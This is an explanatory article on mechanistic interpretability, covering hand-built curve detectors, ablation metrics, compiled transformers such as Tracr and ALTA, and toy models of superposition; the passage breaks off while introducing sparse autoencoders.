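# What toy reconstructions of neural circuits leave out

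## What is a toy reconstruction of a circuit, and what is it for?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to lower the network's error on examples. The finished network may work very well without anybody knowing how. Researchers often explain a mechanism with a toy reconstruction, a deliberately simplified version of it. This may be a small network whose weights they set by hand, or a diagram of the few parts of a large model that seem to produce the behavior. A toy reconstruction is easier to follow than the original mechanism because it leaves things out, but whether it also explains that mechanism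 depends on what it leaves out.

### Curve detectors written by hand

An early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curves. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes by multiplying numbers from the layer below by weights, adding up the results, and replacing a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). Each of the ten neurons responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away from that angle. The network learned to detect curves even though training rewarded it only for putting pictures into the right category.

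In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how earlier layers build these neurons. Simple detectors for edges and stripes at one angle combine into detectors for rough lines, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into curve detectors. The team then checked this account by setting the weights of a blank network by hand so that it would detect curves in the same way. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe this as a clean-room reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in around 50,000 weights. One person could specify that many because each family of neurons is roughly one pattern in many rotations, so a rule for one orientation supplies the others.

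The researchers showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the hand-written neurons approximated the trained ones. But the trained neurons respond to a curve in much the same way whatever its color, brightness or texture, and the hand-written ones lack this robustness to color and texture. Less visibly, a network that people build from what they understand will also leave out small weights whose role they don't understand. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had reported many such weights in a long tail of smaller connections leading into the curve neurons.

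Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve detectors in the same layer that a neuron-by-neuron comparison could not have found. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Some patterns matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered, filling several gaps in the family. The autoencoder also split a neuron that earlier researchers had labeled a "double curve" detector, mainly into two single-curve patterns and a leftover double-curve pattern that shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder toward sparser descriptions. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey.

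The philosopher Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the hand-written network as a "recomposition", in which scientists take a mechanism apart, assign each part a function, then reassemble the parts to see whether the result behaves like the original. Rabiza concludes from the resemblance that the analysis accurately reflects the organization of the curve circuit, which is a bit more than the test supports. The resemblance shows that building curves out of lines is enough to produce the trained neurons' responses to drawn curves, but not that the trained neurons use nothing else. They presumably use something else too, since they also cope with color and texture.

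### The parts of a transformer

Much of the research has since moved from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers, often thousands of them. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

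new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

The vector at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. This lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it divides its attention among the positions it can attend to, in shares that add up to 1, and adds a mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream in the same proportions. In "Anna dropped the vase because she", a head working at "she" might give most of its attention to "Anna" and carry over the fact that the subject is a woman. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector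 into a longer list of numbers, applies a function such as ReLU to each number, and compresses the list again. Barez and colleagues describe attention heads as mainly routing information, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for instance that a passage is in French. Features are often directions in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input. The more French the passage, the further the activations lie along that direction. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if changing it changes the related behavior. They caution that finding a direction that makes a chat model refuse more or fewer requests, as researchers have done, does not show that this direction is the model's entire representation of refusal.

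A circuit is a set of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces one behavior. The claim can be wrong or incomplete.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can store extra features along these, though the features then overlap somewhat. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that this makes weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for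 large language models, because neurons can mix meanings for other reasons. The hand-written curve network didn't have this problem because each of its neurons was given one meaning.

### Ablation, and how to score a circuit

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its output and seeing what changes. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Suppose an attention head writes 6 into one slot of the residual stream on the sentence under study, 5 on average over many sentences, and 2 on some other sentence. Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resampling ablation replaces it with 2.

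The choice of replacement value can change the result. Later layers may never have received a 0 in that slot during training, so zero ablation can do damage just because the value is unusual. Mean ablation keeps the usual level and removes only what was particular to this sentence, though the average may also be a value that no real sentence produces. Resampling uses a value the head does produce, but it brings in information about a different sentence, which can push the model toward a wrong answer.

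Researchers often measure the damage by the loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving the correct next token a low probability. Loss recovered is the share of the damage that disappears when they put back only the parts a hypothesis names:

loss recovered = (loss with everything ablated − loss with only the named parts restored) ÷ (loss with everything ablated − loss of the full model)

Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0. Ablating all the components in question raises the loss to 5.0, and restoring only the proposed circuit lowers it to 2.6. The circuit recovers (5.0 − 2.6) ÷ (5.0 − 2.0), or 80% of the loss. If a gentler form of ablation had raised the loss only to 3.0, and restoring the circuit still lowered it to 2.6, the score would be 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 40%, for the same circuit with the same final loss. The percentage therefore means little unless one knows which ablation was used.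 It is also usually an average over many inputs, so 80% can describe a circuit that does fairly well on all of them or one that does very well on most and fails badly on a few.

Loss recovered is one measure of circuit faithfulness, which is how closely the model's output stays the same when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stricter standard for a simpler model that stands in for the original. It requires the simpler model to compute its outputs in the same way as the original, not just match them. A multiplication table and a pocket calculator agree on 7 × 8, but the table has no entry for 130 × 46. Inputs like this are out of distribution, meaning they differ in kind from those used for training or for fitting the explanation. Two mechanisms that had looked alike tend to give different outputs on such inputs.

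A further limit of ablation is that it can show that a component matters to a behavior without establishing what the component does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A circuit diagram that labels each part with a function therefore claims more than an ablation can establish. The paper gives an example from zebra finches. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions further along, so the breakdown was poor evidence of what the silenced region itself does. A related problem occurs in transformers. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

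### Five kinds of toy reconstruction

Toy reconstructions differ in where their weights come from, and therefore in what anyone knows about them for certain.

- In a network with hand-set weights, such as the curve network, a person chooses every number. The builders have ground truth: they know the mechanism for certain because they put it there.
- In a compiled transformer, a compiler such as Tracr writes the weights from a human-readable program, with no training. Here too there is ground truth.
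- A trained toy model is a small network that learns one simple task by gradient descent. A standard case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Nobody put the mechanism in, so someone has to discover it, but the network is small enough to search thoroughly.
- A simplified copy is a more readable model that researchers fit to imitate a trained model, or make by simplifying its parts, and then study in its place.
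- A diagram has no weights of its own. It names some parts of a trained model and says what each one does, as in the two-step picture of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Researchers test it by ablating the rest of the model.

These kinds lead to different mistakes. With hand-set weights or a compiled transformer, the toy's mechanism is known, and the only doubt is whether a trained network does anything similar. With a simplified copy, a researcher can describe the copy correctly and still be wrong about the original. That risk applies to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which reports a curve circuit in a vision transformer. Line detectors combine into curve detectors much as they do in InceptionV1, even though the two architectures have little in common. This is encouraging for the 2021 account, but the circuit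 comes from a replacement model, so it is evidence about the transformer only to the extent that the replacement is mechanistically faithful.

### Harmless omissions and convenient distortions

Philosophers of science have long discussed when a simplified model can explain anything. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, uses "idealization" to mean intentionally distorting a theory, and two of the three kinds matter most here. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the thing under study. Leaving out color may be minimalist if the question is how neurons come to prefer an orientation. Galilean idealization distorts a system to make it tractable, in the expectation that later work will restore the details. *Zoom In* does this on a small scale when it draws the connection between two curve neurons as a single grid of weights, leaving out a ReLU on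 the real path. The third kind uses several models with different distortions side by side. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common test for whether an idealization is harmless, which is to replace the false assumption with a correct one and see whether the predictions change much. Not everyone thinks that models pass this test. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many idealizations distort the very features that make a difference, so nobody can neatly separate the accurate parts of a model from the false ones. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take a middle position, that scientists can check an idealization without fully reversing it. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to check their idealizations, because they have the complete trained network and can put a missing part back.

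### Four uses, and what each requires

Sometimes a researcher only wants to show that a mechanism is possible. The hand-written curve network proves that a few layers of weighted sums and ReLUs can turn edges into curve detectors. The trained network need not use this mechanism, but it must have the same type of building blocks, and enough of them. If the researcher also suggests that trained networks might work this way, then gradient descent must be able to find such weights. A person can write down weights of any size and precision, including weights that training may never reach.

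A toy reconstruction can also test a method for discovering circuits, because the toy's circuit is already known. For the result to apply to a trained network, the two networks don't need to share a mechanism, but they do need to be similar in whatever makes circuits easy or hard for the method to find. A compiled transformer with one feature per dimension and no later components to compensate for damage is an easy case, so success on it is weak evidence that the method will work on a large language model, where features may overlap and ablated heads have partial substitutes. Failure on the toy is more informative, but it can also mislead. For example, a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate overlapping features, so it may do badly on a network that has none.

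A toy reconstruction can also state a hypothesis. Words like "this head tracks the subject" are vague, but to build a working model, a researcher has to specify what each part receives, computes and passes on. The hypothesis doesn't have to be true of the trained network yet, but parts of the toy must map to parts of the network, or no experiment could count against it. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation they think a component performs, and then to derive where and when disturbing it should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. They would also treat the choice of unit as part of the hypothesis. For example, the 2021 account of the ten neurons could be right about each of them and still give an incomplete picture of curve detection in InceptionV1, because some of the curve detectors were not neurons.

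The most demanding use of a toy reconstruction is to summarize how a trained model works. For the summary to be accurate, the network must compute its output by the mechanism shown, and what the summary omits must make little difference on the inputs people care about, including any that are out of distribution. Evidence that large models contain circuits does not show that a particular toy circuit describes a particular large model well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the modular-addition circuit came from a toy model, then points to circuits in large models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close a line of text is to its end. It concludes that computation through specialized circuits is not an artifact of toy models, which may well be right.

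Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their claim about curve detectors, and the hand-written network was the last. The others included generating images that make the neurons respond as strongly as possible, rotating real photographs to watch one neuron's response give way to the next, and checking that later layers use the curve neurons to build circles and spirals. Even together, the seven arguments left open the possibility that the neurons also respond to another kind of stimulus, though only rarely or weakly. This was a lot of work for ten neurons. By Olah's count in 2020, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

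A summary can also be accurate at one level of description and wrong at another. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. In such a model, a diagram that names individual attention heads can become outdated with further training, even when a description of the algorithm remains correct.

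## How is a program compiled into a transformer, and what does that simplify?

A compiler can set a transformer's weights automatically, so people don't have to set them by hand as they did for the curve network. This works only if the program uses operations that a transformer can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language with only such operations, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

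### Programs that a transformer can run

A RASP program operates on whole sequences. It starts with two, the input tokens and their positions counted from 0, and each step produces another sequence of the same length. An elementwise operation, which is the kind of work an MLP layer does, computes each entry from the entries at the same position in earlier sequences. For example, multiplying the positions of "hello" by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

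A program moves information between positions using select and then aggregate, which together do the job of an attention head. Select compares every position with every other by a yes-or-no test, such as whether one comes before the other, and records the results in a grid of ones and zeros. Aggregate takes this grid and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values that position selected. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30, a position that selects the first two gets 15.

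RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A finished program therefore gives an upper limit on how many layers and heads its task requires. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for tasks such as sorting and checking that brackets balance. They didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one by hand in any programming language.

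A three-line program is enough to compute, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` is elementwise. It gives 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives the fraction.

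### From program to weights in six steps

Weiss and colleagues could tell from a program how many layers and heads it needed, but they still trained a network to get the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) replaced the training with a compiler of the same name, which works in six steps.

1. It traces which variable depends on which. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions.
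2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. For `is_x` it contains only 0 and 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. An elementwise operation becomes a piece of an MLP layer, and a select with its aggregate becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each variable is ready before another part needs it.
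5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and joins the parts into one model. At this stage every dimension still has a label.
6. It converts the model into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, and the input is x a c x. Tracr adds a start marker and a padding token, which makes six possible tokens. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input embeddings, the values the network starts with: six dimensions for the token, five for the position, and one that always contains 1. The other two are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. After the last layer, the residual stream at the four positions looks like this:

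| Dimensions | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token (6) | embedding | 1 in "x" | 1 in "a" | 1 in "c" | 1 in "x" |
| position (5) | embedding | 1 in "0" | 1 in "1" | 1 in "2" | 1 in "3" |
| constant (1) | embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` (1) | first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` (1) | second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and must start with attention, so this network has four layers. The first and last write nothing. The first MLP layer fills in `is_x`, and the second attention layer averages it. At c, the head gives a third of its attention to each of x, a and c, where `is_x` is 1, 0 and 0, so it writes 1/3. At the final x, it spreads its attention evenly over four positions, and `is_x` is 1 at two of them, so it writes 1/2. The output step reads the answer from the last dimension.

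### What the construction fixes in advance

Gradient descent would probably have arranged almost everything in this network differently.

Every variable has its own dimensions in every layer, including layers that don't use it. The counting network carries the identities of a, b and c through every layer, though the program only checks whether a token is x. Each variable is also stored in particular entries of the vector, so a person can read its value directly. Lindner and colleagues write that real models use a more compressed representation and likely reuse dimensions for several features.

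A compiled transformer stores most variables as one-hot codes, which have one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and zeros in the rest. The code for position 3 is therefore no closer to the code for position 4 than to the code for position 40. Many current language models instead encode position by rotating the vectors that an attention head compares through angles that depend on the position, which makes exact positions harder to pick out. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) considered a head meant to look back by one exact distance in a model with the settings used for long texts. When built in the usual way, the head still gives wrong distances at least 61% of the matching score it gives the right one.

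Attention in a compiled transformer is almost binary. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, the start marker 1/2, and all others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. A position's share of attention grows exponentially with its score, so a selected position gets e^50 times the share of the start marker. The marker gets significant attention only when the head selects nothing else. Trained heads can mix positions in any proportions. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to copy the attention patterns of a RASP program for a counting task. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its patterns closely resembled the program's. Without training on those patterns, their networks found the RASP solution only occasionally. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the match was only partial for string reversal.

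The compiled MLP layers are lookup tables, with an entry for every possible input value, or every pair of values if there are two inputs. If the input is continuous, the layer sorts it into one of many narrow buckets and returns the output for that bucket. A trained MLP layer is instead fitted to examples, which do not determine what it should output for values they do not include. A trained neuron may also serve several unrelated purposes.

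Compiled transformers have no layer normalization, the step in most language models that divides a vector by its overall size before a layer reads it. This step can make the same stored value large at one token and small at another, depending on what else is in the vector, so a circuit that relies on `is_x` being exactly 1 would break. Sah puts the variation in this rescaling at more than 250-fold.

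Most of the weights in a compiled transformer are zero, so each remaining weight has an obvious job. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that this readability comes from the compiler, not from training. The same study found readable individual weights in networks whose training had forced most weights to zero, but not in ordinary dense ones. Trained networks also tend to spread work across more of their components. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares a small trained transformer with a hand-written specification that assigned two jobs, one of them counting depth, to two particular heads. The trained model had heads for both jobs (not the same ones, but the numbering of heads is arbitrary), and it used all eight of its heads to varying degrees.

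Finally, a compiled transformer does one task and gives one definite answer, while a language model does many tasks and outputs probabilities. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in real models often consist of components that make some tokens more likely and others less, and RASP cannot express this.

### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more like trained ones by shrinking the residual stream. They added a single weight matrix, W, between the residual stream and the layers. W compresses what each layer writes from 14 numbers to fewer, and its transpose expands the shorter vector back to 14 numbers when a layer reads it. They froze all the other weights and trained W by gradient descent, penalizing wrong final outputs and differences between each layer's output and that of the original network.

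The counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting noticeably worse. Below 6, its performance suffered. The researchers knew what each original dimension meant, so they could see what W had done with them. In the 8-dimensional version, which they examined closely, the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and the token dimension for x had mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for a, b and c were gone. The position codes overlapped, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. `is_x` and the token dimension for x also overlapped somewhat, probably because they carry nearly the same information. Much of this fits earlier work on toy models of superposition, but here the network was running an algorithm with more than one step.

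After compression, the sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from the original's. To sort 30, 10, 20, its program counts how many tokens are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the target positions, and an attention head moves each token to its target. Lindner and colleagues compared the two networks' layer outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average stayed at about 0.8. They traced the gap to the target position, which the original network stores as a one-hot code and the compressed network seems to store as a single number.

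This matters because networks are compiled to provide ground truth. Suppose somebody tests an interpretability method on the compressed sorting network, and the method finds one direction along which the activations grow with the target position. According to the compiler's labels, that answer is wrong, while a method that reported a one-hot code would be scored as correct even though the code is no longer there. To find out what the network does, a researcher would have to reverse-engineer it, which the compiler was supposed to make unnecessary. The program may still be right at a coarser level, since the compressed network probably does count smaller tokens and then move each token to its place. So it could still be used to check claims about the algorithm, though not about how the network stores its variables. The change did not show up in the accuracy score, and it happened even though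 training could adjust only W.

Rotating the residual stream is a gentler way to make compiled networks less convenient, because variables no longer line up with single entries. Someone who knows the rotation can undo it, so the ground truth is still available, but the variables still don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues suggest this for tests that need the variables to be less obvious. More generally, they advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Other researchers have since built benchmarks from compiled programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts 121 programs in TracrBench and 86 in InterpBench.

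### Which restrictions later compilers lift

ALTA (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a language and compiler from Google DeepMind and Google, lifts three of Tracr's restrictions. It allows loops by reusing the same layer, lets attention heads use relative positions, such as "the token just before this one", and replaces complete lookup tables with short lists of rules. To check whether a string is in a list of words, a table needs an entry for every possible string of that length, while a list of rules needs only one entry per word. For SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the ALTA program has more than 10^60 possible combinations of variable values. The compiled network handles it with fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP dimensions, though it may need up to 512 layers. Like Tracr, ALTA uses one-hot codes and binary attention and leaves out layer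 normalization.

Shaw and colleagues also tested whether training finds the algorithms they compiled. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A sequential program does this by moving along the string, one position per layer, and flipping a bit at each 1. Another program counts all the 1s with a single attention head, then looks up in a table whether the count is odd. Both programs are always right when compiled. They then trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 characters and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. All of the trained transformers behaved like the counting program would if its table covered only the counts seen in training. They gave correct answers for some longer strings, but failed when a string had more 1s than any training example.

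The sequential program is simpler by one measure. In its relative-position version, cut down to what the training examples require, it has 7 rules, compared with 31 for the counting program. But the trained networks behaved like the counting program, which needs the fewest layers. Shaw and colleagues compared only behavior here, so the trained networks may still have differed from the counting program inside. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that training would find the same algorithm that a compiled transformer uses.

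Researchers use other languages in the RASP family mainly to work out what transformers can compute. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) introduces one of these, PSL, for transformers that generate text token by token. The standard way to build a transformer from a program in another, C-RASP, needs about two dimensions of width per program variable, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that using nearly orthogonal directions might reduce that number. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does the reverse, turning transformers into RASP programs.

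By late 2026, AI agents could do the compiler's job, writing a transformer's weights without any special language. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) told agents to set the weights in code, without any training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, every run on 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, ended with 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters, and most of them carried out a textbook algorithm. The agents still needed an algorithm to write down, and they did less well on four language tasks for which nobody knows a complete one. On one of these, judging whether a review is positive, the best network used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that flips positive words after a "not". On another, recognizing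 paraphrases, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

The restriction to one task per model has also weakened, because researchers now put compiled circuits inside pretrained language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) still did this by training a pretrained model to imitate the layers of a compiled one. In March 2026 the company Percepta announced a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps (Percepta, *Field Notes*). Sah classes it as a dedicated machine, not a general language model. The Qwenputer project compiled a whole processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

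Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, went on to compile a small trained network. They trained a story generator under strict limits on its arithmetic, so that the compiler could reproduce it exactly, and put it in 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The two parts hardly interact, because a flag mutes Qwen's own layers while the generator writes a story, and the new layers output zero on ordinary text. The limits on arithmetic may have made the generator worse. It scores 1.145 bits per character on new stories, compared with 0.894 for a far smaller network without those limits (lower is better), though the two networks also differ in other ways.

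Sah's circuits come closest to the conditions inside a real model. Built without training examples, they do six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication with 99.17% accuracy inside IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 100% inside Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Each circuit handles layer normalization by carrying a reference value of known size next to the value it works on. Normalization rescales both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The circuits also work with each model's own position encoding.

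Sah widened the residual stream to give the compiled circuits their own dimensions, separate from the model's original ones. Sah argues that a pretrained model has no unused dimensions, because its activations vary to some extent in every direction, and clearing any direction would erase something. When Sah tried to fit the circuits within the existing width, the model failed either the arithmetic or the language tests. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the widening added 2,555 dimensions to the original 2,560, for circuits whose nonzero weights make up less than 0.06% of the total.

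## Do toy models of superposition describe how trained models store and use features?

Sah found no free dimensions in a pretrained language model, as one would expect if the superposition hypothesis is right that such models store more features than they have dimensions. Most later work on this hypothesis builds on the trained toy model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They knew of no earlier work that had clearly shown superposition in a neural network.

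The toy network has to pass a long list of numbers through a narrow layer and then recover the list. Each number is one feature. It is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The first line compresses the list x into a shorter vector h, and each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The second line reads every feature back along its own direction, adds a constant b, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make this loss small on average:

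loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs, and the researcher chooses it.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a network has two equally important features and one dimension to store them in. It could store only the first, with W = [1, 0], and always output the average value for the second. Or it could store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

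If the features are 0.8 and 0, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the features exactly. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5. This error is called interference, and here it arises only when both features are active at once.

Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. Ignoring the second feature gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension gives an average of p²/3, because both features are active with probability p² and their squared errors then sum to 1/3 on average.

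| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if the network ignores one | Loss if they share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once p falls below 4/7, though this threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, ignoring it is better at p = 50% (0.010 against 0.046), but sharing is better at p = 10% (0.0018 against 0.0031).

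Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to each neighbor's output, and a negative b can remove such small amounts. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

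*Toy Models of Superposition* says that the geometry of its features seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. It expresses more confidence that superposition itself would occur in real networks. Researchers from three other organizations repeated some of the experiments. One group, Redwood Research, found that the conditions under which features share dimensions look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU.

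### Features that occur together

Features of real text are correlated. For example, a page that mentions flour is more likely than most to mention an oven. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore trained networks to compress lists of which words appear in pieces of internet text. They conclude that the usual account of superposition, which treats interference as noise that the network must minimize and filter out, is incomplete for such data. Their networks grouped related words into clusters and arranged some words in cycles, as language models do. Both patterns were more common with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

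It makes sense that related features can overlap without adding much error. If "flour" is present, "oven" probably is too, so a little spillover from one to the other moves the output toward the right value. Elhage and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in artificial data. When features always occurred together, training placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When space was very short, it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. The overlapping position codes in the compressed Tracr network are similar.

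The assumption that features are independent is fairly easy to repair, since the same kind of network produces more realistic arrangements on more realistic data. Correlations in text are therefore enough to produce clusters and cycles, though this doesn't establish that those in language models have the same cause.

### A circle of weekdays, or seven spokes

The toy model also assumes that each feature is a single direction. The best-known exception is the days of the week, whose average activations in several language models lie around a circle in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether these models use the whole circle or only seven points on it.

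In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. Earlier work had treated such a circle as one feature. By their definition, a feature is truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They proposed a revised superposition hypothesis in which activations are a sum of many sparse features, each of which may take up several dimensions and lies nearly at right angles to the others. They also reported that phrases like "early morning" shift the activations for a day slightly toward the day before, while late times shift them toward the day after, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

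Gupta and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. At an early layer, they pushed the activations around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small for steps close to a weekday and large for steps between weekdays. It was smoother when they pushed at a layer near the output, which may be why another 2026 study had seen smooth behavior.

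They then looked for text that would move the activations between two days on the circle. Clock times moved them by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases about the weather such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activations toward the center of the circle along the line for one of the days, not around it toward the other. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement mostly intact.

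This partly supports the toy model's assumption. Seven lines from a center, with distance along a line standing for confidence, closely resemble seven straight features. But independent features would not be expected to fall into calendar order, which the original toy model does not explain. The evidence for separate states also has limits. Some of the pattern in the early-layer experiment comes from the model's scores for the weekday names as possible next words, though a weaker pattern remains without them. And because there are only seven weekdays, they are perhaps the concept most likely to turn out discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color to later work. They also cite a 2026 study in which Llama answers questions about cycles like the week with ordinary base-10 addition, so a model does not necessarily use a circle in its activations to compute the answer.

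### Importance and frequency

A researcher who builds a toy model knows how often each feature occurs and how much it matters. Nobody knows either for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues listed estimating both as an open problem. Rare features must matter to some extent, since language models can answer questions about people whose names presumably make up less than a millionth of their training text.

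*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied a later version of the toy model with 1,000 features of different frequencies. The model represented more frequent features better, and it stored most features either at nearly full length or hardly at all. Changing the weight decay, a setting that engineers choose independently of the text, changed the degree of superposition. So knowing how often every feature occurs and how much it matters would not be enough to predict how many features a language model stores.

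### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is a standard problem called sparse coding, and that the difficulty would be its size. Sparse autoencoders became the usual tool for it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations:

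f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

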